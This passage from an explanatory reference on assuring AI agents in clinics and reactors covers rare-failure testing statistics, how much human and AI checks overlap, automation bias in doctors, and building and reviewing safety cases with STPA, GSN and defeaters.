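But if the descriptions are too detailed, every patient is unique and no amount of testing would count as coverage. Pal and Bhattacharya warn that splitting states by irrelevant features can distort the measure. The clinic should split states by whatever could change the right action or make a mistake more likely, such as kidney function, potassium level, other medicines and the length of the record. It can then count its test runs in each combination and see which combinations have almost none.

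### Failures too rare to test for

For a target of one failure in a billion runs, the rule of three requires three billion clean runs. At one run per minute, they would take about 5,700 years. A thousand simulators in parallel could finish in under six years, but the evidence would count only if the simulated patients matched real ones closely enough to reveal one-in-a-billion problems, and if nobody changed the agent in the meantime.

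Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route, prompted by targets such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, which start with an observer's prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and who then sees t₀ hours without a failure:

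probability of a further t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the test, but that belief needs justification. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. They would essentially have to believe in those odds before testing began.

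A developer's record with earlier products provides limited prior evidence. If its last n products all met their target, and we know nothing else, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product therefore still has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which a vendor would struggle to show if it had just replaced the model inside its agent. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but still far too little for the most extreme targets.

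Testers can gain more by testing where rare failures are most likely. Suppose the clinic builds 3,000 test cases from the 1% of patients whose other medicines should change the dose. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in that group falls from 10% to 0.1%. The group makes up 1% of patients, so it adds at most about one in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 300,000 patients to include that many relevant cases. The calculation depends on the clinic knowing how common the group is and choosing realistic examples from it. It also covers only dangers somebody thought to look for, so the clinic still needs some ordinary patients in its tests to find the others.

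The remaining option is to limit the harm the agent can do, so that it doesn't have to be as reliable. The clinic could have its ordering software refuse any increase above a fixed size, or hold every order until a pharmacist has seen it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar policy in the UK nuclear industry, whose guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support that figure. Any further protection a plant needs has to come from separate safety systems.

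Suppose the clinic's agent writes an unsafe order once in 1,000 runs and a separate check misses one unsafe order in 100. The clinic can multiply these rates to estimate that unsafe orders will get through about once in 100,000 runs, but only if it measured the check's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Similarly, a patient record that leads the agent to make a mistake may also lead the check to miss it.

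## When people and AI check each other

The separate check on an AI agent is often a person. At the heart clinic, a pharmacist could review the agent's orders, or the agent could review a doctor's orders. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that evaluators misjudge an agent's safety if they score it alone, because the agent and a person may each catch dangers the other misses. A danger gets through only when both miss it. An agent with a mediocre score could still make the work much safer if it and the person tend to miss different things.

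### The dispute over LabSafety Bench

Radpour's main example is *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI advice in scientific laboratories. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics labs. For each scenario, the model has to list the hazards and, in a separate test, predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action. A model judge then calculates the share of the experts' points that the answer covered.

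In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. The experts listed three risks: the vapour could catch fire, hot containers or spilled solvent could burn someone, and breathing the vapour could harm people's health. GPT-4o described three ways a fire could start but missed the other two risks.

GPT-4o-mini was the best model at identifying hazards, averaging 67.85%. The top scores were higher for predicting consequences (85.85%) and for text-only multiple-choice questions (86.55%). All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work, and that researchers should use them only under human oversight.

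Radpour thinks it is arbitrary to dismiss an AI as unsafe because it finds only 60% to 70% of hazards. Zhou and colleagues do not derive the 70% figure from a level of acceptable risk, and doing so would be hard because how many hazards an AI can safely miss depends on who else is checking. But they also worried about AI systems that run experiments autonomously, and if nobody else is checking, the agent's own score is the right one to use. They already recommend a human check, so the disagreement is partly about how much that check helps. More than 30% of the graduate researchers they surveyed at the University of Notre Dame reported moderate to high trust in language models' suggestions, and a person who trusts the AI too readily is a weak second check.

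Both papers cite a 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs in India, where static electricity ignited an ethanol pipeline. Zhou and colleagues use it to illustrate what bad AI advice could lead to, and Radpour to illustrate what people overlook without a reminder. The accident had conventional causes, so it is weak evidence for either view. Neither paper measured how people and AI perform together.

### How far the misses overlap

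In Radpour's central calculation, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The pair misses 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone. For a tired person on a night shift who misses 50% alone, the same AI would cut that to 15%.

Radpour expects the misses to be largely independent because people overlook things when they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to a danger, and a language model does not get tired. This argument is good for lapses of attention but less convincing for hazards that are hard to recognise however alert the observer is. Suppose half the hazards are obvious and half are obscure. The person misses 5% of the obvious ones and 35% of the obscure ones, and the AI misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are 20% and 30%, so they would together miss 6% of hazards if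 their misses were independent. Instead they miss 9%, even though neither has influenced the other.

Nuclear engineers have a method for estimating this kind of overlap between human errors. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. It has five levels of *dependence*, the degree to which one check is more likely to fail when another has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the handbook's five equations and combine them into one. If k is the second check's miss rate under independence, then:

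miss rate after the first check has missed = a + (1 − a) × k

The weight a is 0 when there is no dependence and 1 when the second check fails every time the first does. The following table, calculated for this reference, applies the five levels to Radpour's example. The person checks first and the AI second, so k is 30%.

| Dependence | Weight a | AI's miss rate on hazards the person missed | Share that both miss |
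|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 30% | 6% |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 8% |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 13% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

At moderate dependence, the AI still catches more than half of what the person misses. At high dependence it catches about a third, and at complete dependence it catches none.

The table shows a range of possibilities, but the clinic can't tell from it which row applies. Swain and Guttmann devised the equations for successive human actions, not for a person and an AI. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park estimated some weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate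 rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the list includes only pairs that failed together at least once, so it probably makes dependence look stronger than it usually is.

Software engineers have better evidence that separate workers make the same mistakes. Some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a majority vote on the output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million inputs.

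The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the inputs right. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 inputs. More than one actually failed on 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed together.

The causes were mostly shared misconceptions. To test whether three points lay on a straight line, some students checked whether the angle they formed was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Poor communication or a shared teacher can't easily explain the pattern, because the common faults the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities.

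Knight and Leveson caution that their experiment used one fairly small problem, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one. They found that engineers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates, and the same is true for a pharmacist and an AI. A pharmacist and an AI presumably differ more than two computer science students do, but language models learn largely from text that people wrote and may pick up the same misconceptions. The medical agents that reached false consensus were even less independent, because they shared one model in each run.

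### When people stop looking

The calculations so far assume that the person searches just as hard with an AI as without one. To see how much that matters, suppose the AI looks first, misses 30% of hazards, and the person acts on every correct warning. The pair then fails only on hazards that the AI missed and the person also misses:

pair's miss rate = 0.3 × person's miss rate on what the AI missed

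The pair does better than the unaided person, who misses 20%, only if the person's miss rate on those hazards is below about 67% (0.2 ÷ 0.3). Under independence, that rate equals the person's overall miss rate, which could therefore more than triple before the pair did worse than the unaided person did originally. This wide margin supports Radpour.

The margin shrinks if the person stops searching wherever the AI gives no warning. Someone who relies on the AI completely will miss everything it misses, which raises the pair's miss rate to 30%. Radpour describes uncritical deference to wrong AI output as the most dangerous situation.

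On the same assumptions, over-reliance can make the pair worse than the unaided person only if the AI misses more hazards than the person does. If the AI missed only 10% of hazards, the pair would miss at most 10%, even if the person never looked. But an AI that does better on average may do worse on a particular kind of hazard, such as drug interactions missing from its database, and a pharmacist who has stopped looking would no longer catch those.

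Experiments with radiologists suggest that people can cross the 67% line. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
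|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If people overlooked the hazards the AI missed as often as these readers made errors, the pair in Radpour's example would miss about 24% of hazards with an inexperienced person and 16% with a very experienced one. The 24% rate is worse than having no AI. But rating a mammogram is a different task from spotting hazards, and a wrong rating on the screen may mislead people more than a missing warning does.

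Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors who could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and each worked through six invented cases. One group's advice was error-free, and the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other's. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

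A study from August 2026 gives a fuller picture because its doctors answered each question alone before they saw the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. The AI system, CORA, showed its answer with citations to medical sources, and the doctors could then change their own answers. The published counts imply this breakdown:

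| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The doctor and CORA were both wrong 44 times, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent. CORA's error rate was 12.5% overall and 20.5% when the doctor was wrong, which gives a THERP weight of about 9%, between low and moderate dependence. The doctors hadn't yet seen CORA's answers, so this overlap probably comes from questions that were hard for both. The departure from independence is fairly small, and in that respect Radpour's assumption holds up well.

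The bigger problem came when the doctors chose their final answers. The doctor's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong 44 times (6%), but the doctor's final answer was wrong 128 times (17.4%). In 61 of those 128 cases, the doctor kept a wrong answer although CORA had given the right one. In another 23, the doctor gave up a right answer, and CORA was wrong in 17 of those.

With CORA, the doctors' accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was more accurate, at 87.5%. This is a common result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but not clearly better than AI alone. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion about doctors and medical AI.

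Citations helped the doctors recognise good advice, but also made bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its citations more generously. Still, a pharmacist who sees "no interactions found" next to a link to the database might be less inclined to check the medicine list.

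Other trials are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE caught most of them, and together they and AMIE made fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is limited evidence that doctors weren't copying, because a doctor who copied a correct assessment might write much the same note as one who reached it independently.

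### Testing the pair

The clinic could test its own arrangement by planting errors in a set of realistic orders, such as an increase in spironolactone for a patient who takes potassium supplements. Pharmacists would review some orders alone and others with the agent's help, and the agent would review all of them alone. For a fair comparison, the clinic would have to assign orders to pharmacists at random, and no pharmacist should see the same order twice.

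The clinic would need to record which errors the pharmacist and the agent each missed, because average miss rates of 20% and 30% are compatible with any overlap from none to 20%. It could estimate the weight a from the errors that both missed when working alone, but it would need many cases. If both missed 16 of 200 planted errors, the joint miss rate would be 8%, but the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 13%, which covers independence through roughly high dependence. The clinic should also look at what the missed errors had in common. If most involved patients with long records, a second check of the same kind would add little for those patients.

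When pharmacists work with the agent, the clinic should count how often they act on its correct warnings and how often they catch errors it didn't flag. Acting on warnings can matter as much as the overlap between the person's misses and the AI's. The doctors who used CORA adopted its correct answer in 64% of the cases they had gotten wrong. If the person in Radpour's example acted on only 64% of the AI's correct warnings, the pair would miss 11% of hazards instead of 6%, even if their misses were independent. Similarly, the physicians who review AI renewals in Utah's pilot are useful only to the extent that they find errors and act on them.

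The clinic could also test having the pharmacist record any concerns before reading the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. This sequence keeps the pharmacist's first review independent, but doctors in the CORA study followed the same sequence and still gave up 23 right answers.

False alarms need counting too. Radpour treats them as "operational friction", far less serious than a missed hazard. That is usually true of a single warning, but *Trusting the Tool* points out that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 orders are unsafe, and the agent flags seven of them along with 5% of the safe ones. The pharmacist gets about 57 warnings, only seven of them real, and may soon start dismissing them without much thought. A false alarm can also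 harm a patient directly by delaying a dose they need.

LabSafety Bench can't measure this problem because it gives credit for each hazard on the experts' list and doesn't penalize extra ones. GPT-4o-mini scored highest partly because it listed more hazards than other models. When Zhou and colleagues limited every answer to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both overtook it.

A short test with many planted errors will probably make pharmacists look better at catching errors than they are. They will expect errors and look for them, whereas in ordinary work they might see hundreds of safe orders in a row and come to trust the agent. The clinic would learn more by planting a few errors among routine orders over several months, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. It could then see whether pharmacists catch fewer of the agent's misses over time.

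## How a safety case is built

After this testing, the heart clinic would know how often its agent skips the interaction check, how consistent it is from run to run, and which planted errors its pharmacists miss. These results don't show by themselves that the agent is acceptably safe to use, so someone has to argue for that conclusion from them, in a form that other people can challenge.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 760* (2010), a guide to producing safety cases, sets out seven steps. The team describes the system, identifies hazards and their consequences, estimates how severe the consequences would be, estimates how likely they are, evaluates the risk, sets requirements that reduce it, and documents the claims, arguments and evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, warns against leaving the argument until the design is finished, because the writers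 can then do little except defend the design. In Hawkins's method, engineers write the argument one level at a time while they design the system, and look for reasons each level might be wrong before starting the next.

### From the boundary to the requirements

One step of a reactor restart, "verify coolant flow before withdrawing the control rods", can show how a safety case is built. The step is simplified and does not come from any plant's real procedure. Withdrawing the rods makes the reactor produce more heat, and the coolant carries that heat away, so withdrawing them with too little flow could damage the fuel.

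The engineers first define the system's boundary. It should include the agent, its instruments, the motors that move the rods, the operator, and the interlock, which stops the rods under set conditions whatever the agent commands. A boundary drawn around the language model alone would leave out failures such as a broken flow sensor. The engineers also state the conditions of use, which here are planned restarts of one plant by one version of the agent, with an operator in the control room.

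They then look for hazards. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in the *STPA Handbook*. Traditional methods mostly look for components that can fail, but the handbook describes accidents in which nothing broke. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers could have expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

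In STPA, analysts map which parts of a system control which others, and what feedback each controller gets. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a control action can be hazardous, and analysts then consider each action in the system for all four. The hazard here, H-1, is that the rods move out while coolant flow is too low. The control action is the flow check, in which the agent reads the instruments and clears the rods to move.

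| Kind of unsafe action | At the flow check | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent withdraws the rods without checking the flow | The log must show a flow check before every withdrawal |
| Given wrongly | The agent clears the rods to move although the flow is below the limit | The agent may clear the rods only on a reading above the limit |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent checks the flow, waits 20 minutes while a pump slows down, then withdraws the rods | The reading must be less than a minute old when the rods start to move |
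| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent stops watching the flow while the rods are still moving | An interlock must stop the rods if the flow drops below the limit |

"Applied too long" fits the withdrawal better than the check, since the agent might keep withdrawing the rods after the flow has dropped. The interlock also covers that case.

The wording of each entry matters because someone has to test it. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, builds each statement from the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard it leads to. The example is a car's computer that shifts into park while the vehicle is moving. In the same form, the table's first entry becomes "The agent does not provide a flow check before withdrawing the rods [H-1]", which an evaluator can look for in a trace.

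Analysts then ask why a controller would do this. Thomas notes that controllers act on a model of the process they control, and accidents often occur when this model is wrong. The agent might assume the flow is normal because it was normal an hour ago, or it might have lost track of the limit, as the single agent did in the reactor study described earlier.

According to the handbook, in every comparison with older methods, STPA identified all the accident scenarios that they did and many more. Leveson and Thomas are not neutral about STPA, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it. The four kinds of unsafe action are useful prompts, but they can't guarantee a complete list of hazards.

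### Writing the argument

Engineers often set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal is a claim that can be true or false. A strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one. A solution refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report. Context fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms. The links can't form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

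A GSN argument is normally a diagram of boxes and arrows, but an indented list can show the same structure. The figures in this list are invented.

- Goal 1: The risk of withdrawing the rods with too little coolant flow is acceptably low.
  - Context 1: Planned restarts of one plant by version 3 of the agent, with an operator in the control room.
  - Context 2: The plant's operating limits define "too little" and "acceptably low".
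  - Strategy 1: Argue over the ways in which the flow check can go wrong.
    - Goal 2: The agent skips the flow check in fewer than 1 in 1,000 restarts.
      - Evidence 1: Traces of 3,000 simulated restarts, none with a skipped check.
    - Goal 3: When the reading is low or out of date, the agent clears the rods to move in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.
      - Evidence 2: Traces of 3,000 simulated restarts with such readings, none with a wrong clearance.
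    - Goal 4: The interlock stops the rods if the flow drops below the limit.
      - Evidence 3: The interlock's test report.
    - Defeater 1, against Strategy 1: The agent and the interlock read the same flow sensor, so one stuck sensor could mislead both.

Step-level results serve as Evidence 1 and Evidence 2. For Evidence 1, software checks that each trace logs a flow reading before the command to withdraw the rods. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure support Goal 2 with 95% confidence. Goal 3 needs separate runs with bad readings, because the agent never has to hold the rods back when the flow is normal.

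The three-agent system in the reactor study had a completion rate of 78%, but a completion rate can't support any goal in this argument. A run that stalls before the rods move lowers the rate even though nothing dangerous has happened, and a run that skips a check can still count as complete. An agent that never checks the flow could have the same completion rate as one that always does, even if that rate were 100%.

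### Combining claims about steps

Goal 2 concerns one kind of violation at one step, but the restart has 26 steps. If the violation rates of the steps are v₁ to v₂₆, then:

chance of any violation ≤ v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₆

With 26 steps at a 0.1% violation rate each, at most 2.6% of runs contain a violation. Adding the rates counts a run with two violations twice, so the sum can overestimate this share but never underestimate it, whether or not the steps are independent. The exact figure is 2.57% if they are independent and 0.1% if all the violations occur in the same runs.

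Engineers who have tested complete restarts may not need the sum. If 3,000 full runs contain no violation at any step, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate for the whole restart. The sum is useful when the evidence for different steps comes from different tests. Those tests can use only correct inputs, because the first violation in any run always follows steps that met their requirements. But they need to reproduce the long history the agent would have accumulated by the step being tested.

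Testing the steps separately requires more runs, however. Each test has up to a 5% chance of coming out clean by luck when the step's true rate is above 0.1%, and these chances add up across the 26 tests. The simplest way to keep 95% confidence in the 2.6% total is to allow each test a 26th of the 5%, which raises the number of clean runs needed per step from about 3,000 to about 6,250.

The engineers should also include only the steps that matter to the claim in the sum. If four of the 26 steps can lead to the rods moving without enough flow, the bound for that hazard is 0.4%. The other 22 steps may matter for other hazards, or only for the schedule.

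Dependence matters much more when two safeguards back each other up, as the pharmacist and the clinic's agent did. If the agent and the interlock each fail 0.1% of the time, the engineers can claim that both fail together one time in a million only if they can show that the failures are independent. Otherwise, they can claim only 0.1% for the pair. Defeater 1 is a concrete reason to think the failures aren't independent.

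### Looking for defeaters

Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge an argument. A rebutting challenge gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log from the plant in which the agent withdrew the rods with the coolant pumps off. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt that the support offered establishes the claim. Defeater 1 is undercutting, because Goals 2 to 4 could all be true on the test bench and still not establish Goal 1.

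Hawkins works through the example of an insulin pump whose makers claim it is "adequately safe for routine use". The first version of their argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The makers then look for challenges to the argument and choose an answer to each.

| Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Give separate evidence that the document is accurate |
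| Someone may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospitals may use the pump in unplanned ways | Show, once it is in use, that staff follow the user's guide |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Give evidence about how the makers compiled it, and watch for new hazards in use |
| Past experience with pumps shows allergic reactions, which are not in the log | Add the hazard to the log |

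Adding allergic reactions to the log gives the makers a fourth hazard to address in the safety case, and they may have to choose a different material. The log entry alone doesn't make the pump safer.

The best answer to Defeater 1 is to give the reactor's interlock its own sensor. Hawkins recommends keeping the defeater in the safety case, next to its answer. Readers can then see why the plant has a second sensor, and a manager who wants to cut maintenance costs is less likely to remove it.

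*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to document such doubts. Writers record the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. This is most important when they dismiss a defeater, because a reviewer may disagree. The paper also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. If a team lists and answers 40 trivial objections, the case will look well tested even if nobody asked about the shared sensor. A team that doesn't know where to start can use *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts defeaters from published cases into types, though its usefulness to practitioners is still untested.

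### How much confidence does an argument deserve?

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single attribute or measurement. In their method, Assurance 2.0, they assess the logic, the evidence and the remaining doubts separately.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the logic should be mostly deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The reactor argument isn't deductive, because Goal 1 doesn't follow from Goals 2 to 4 unless the engineers add at least two more claims: that no single fault can disable both the agent's check and the interlock, and that the listed ways of going wrong are the only ones that matter. The second claim is very hard to support, and the engineers could have left it out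 of a looser argument.

Evidence should carry weight to the extent that its likelihood depends on whether the claim is true. For example, an agent that skips the flow check once in 100,000 restarts has a 97% chance of producing 3,000 clean traces, while one that skips it once in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The clean record is therefore about 20 times as likely with the first agent. A 78% completion figure from a simulator where the flow is always normal would be about equally likely with either agent, so it carries almost no weight.

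Some doubts will remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, a safety case's writers can defeat a defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt, a risk that anyone who approves the system also accepts. The paper notes that Bloomfield and Rushby don't give thresholds for how strong the evidence must be, so practitioners have to set their own.

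An engineer could put a probability on every claim and calculate a total, but in a deductive argument the doubts add up in the same way as the step violations. Being 99% sure of each of 50 claims guarantees only 50% confidence in the conclusion, which is too low to be of much use to a regulator. The larger problem is that, although the engineer can derive a figure for Goal 2 from test runs, a figure for "the simulator behaves like the plant" would be largely a guess. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour.

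*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. It suggests that in many situations engineers will work on the defeaters until they no longer judge them significant, and then describe their confidence as "adequate". That description is vague, but probably more honest than claiming 98.7%. Numbers are useful when they come from counted events, but for other claims a reader learns more from the reasons and the unanswered doubts.

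### Revising the case

If the vendor replaces version 3 of the agent with version 4, Context 1 no longer describes the system in use. Evidence 1 and Evidence 2 came from the old version, so the engineers have to repeat those tests. The interlock's test report is still valid because the interlock hasn't changed. An explicit structure makes it much easier to see which parts of a case a change affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many safety engineers had trouble keeping cases current because they had no methodical way to trace the effects of a change.

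Events at the plant can also change the case. If an operator finds a skipped check in the trace of a real restart, that trace is evidence against Goal 2, and the engineers need to know about it before the next restart. Hawkins therefore wants the designers to decide in advance what to monitor, based on the challenges they couldn't settle before deployment.

### Cases written to confirm safety

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed.

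*The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave added in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. The manufacturer had written the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and very few of them knew it existed.

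By Haddon-Cave's account, the record included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. Hospital staff could get used to skipped interaction checks in the same way if no patient had yet been harmed.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, and that reviewers have the same bias. She adds that regulators would need far more staff, as well as expertise in every kind of argument a company might make. In Norway, about 100 specialists oversaw 105 offshore installations, while in the US about 60 inspectors covered 3,500. She also notes that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on detailed rules instead of safety cases, and that supporters have produced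 little evidence that safety cases work better. She later summarised her objections in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's offshore safety-case regime, disputed Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. He found no source for it and said that North Sea data didn't support it. He argued that detailed rules have a similar problem of proof, since somebody must show that following them makes a system safe. He agreed that confirmation bias is a danger, which he said is why the UK and Australia rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He also cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the UK regulations had improved the identification and control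 of hazards.

Neither side can settle the matter with accident statistics, because major accidents are rare and countries and industries differ in too many other ways. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of using them. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher who replied to Leveson in the thread, thought that properly done safety cases should be at least as good as detailed rules, but doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently did them properly.

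Leveson's preferred alternative is rules based on historical precedent, but AI agents have very little precedent. An organisation that wants to use an agent in a reactor or a clinic will therefore have to make some kind of safety argument, and the practical problem is keeping the people who write it from fooling themselves.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", make them short, and give operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. The UK military's manual on air system safety cases, the MAA's *MASSC*, now has a chapter on the pitfalls he identified. Hawkins has developers challenge their own argument at every level before independent reviewers examine it. Assurance 2.0 adds counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. For the reactor, that person would probably start with what the agent and the interlock have in common.

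These remedies are sensible, but nobody has shown how much bias they remove. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a case free of bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Traces can help because an independent reviewer can search them for skipped checks without relying on the developer's summary.

### Can a model review the argument?

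Reviewing a safety case is slow. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions that an air traffic control case can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and had four language models review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and gave comments too general to help the writers. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so current ones may do better. But the study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all three while missing the most important flaw. Similarly, the model judges described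 earlier could be right about most of their flags and still miss many failures.

Models can also propose defeaters for people to consider. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. One concerns a single point of failure, the same kind of problem as the shared flow sensor. Generating defeaters is a fairly safe use of a model, since a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Using a model to approve the case is riskier, particularly if the same model runs the agent or wrote the argument.

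In the 2014 thread, Rae suggested experiments on which errors human reviewers catch and whether they catch fewer when told that a system is probably safe. The same experiments would work with models as reviewers. An engineer could plant flaws in copies of a finished case, for example by removing the interlock's separate sensor or swapping in test results from an older version of the agent, and count how many the people and the models each find.

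## What aviation, nuclear power and medicine require

Whether an organisation must write a safety case depends on its industry. The operator of a British reactor needs one under its licence. Airliner manufacturers mostly follow prescribed methods of analysis and development instead, and in medicine the requirement depends on the country and the product. The fields also differ on whether human error can be quantified, which matters because AI agents often take over a person's task.

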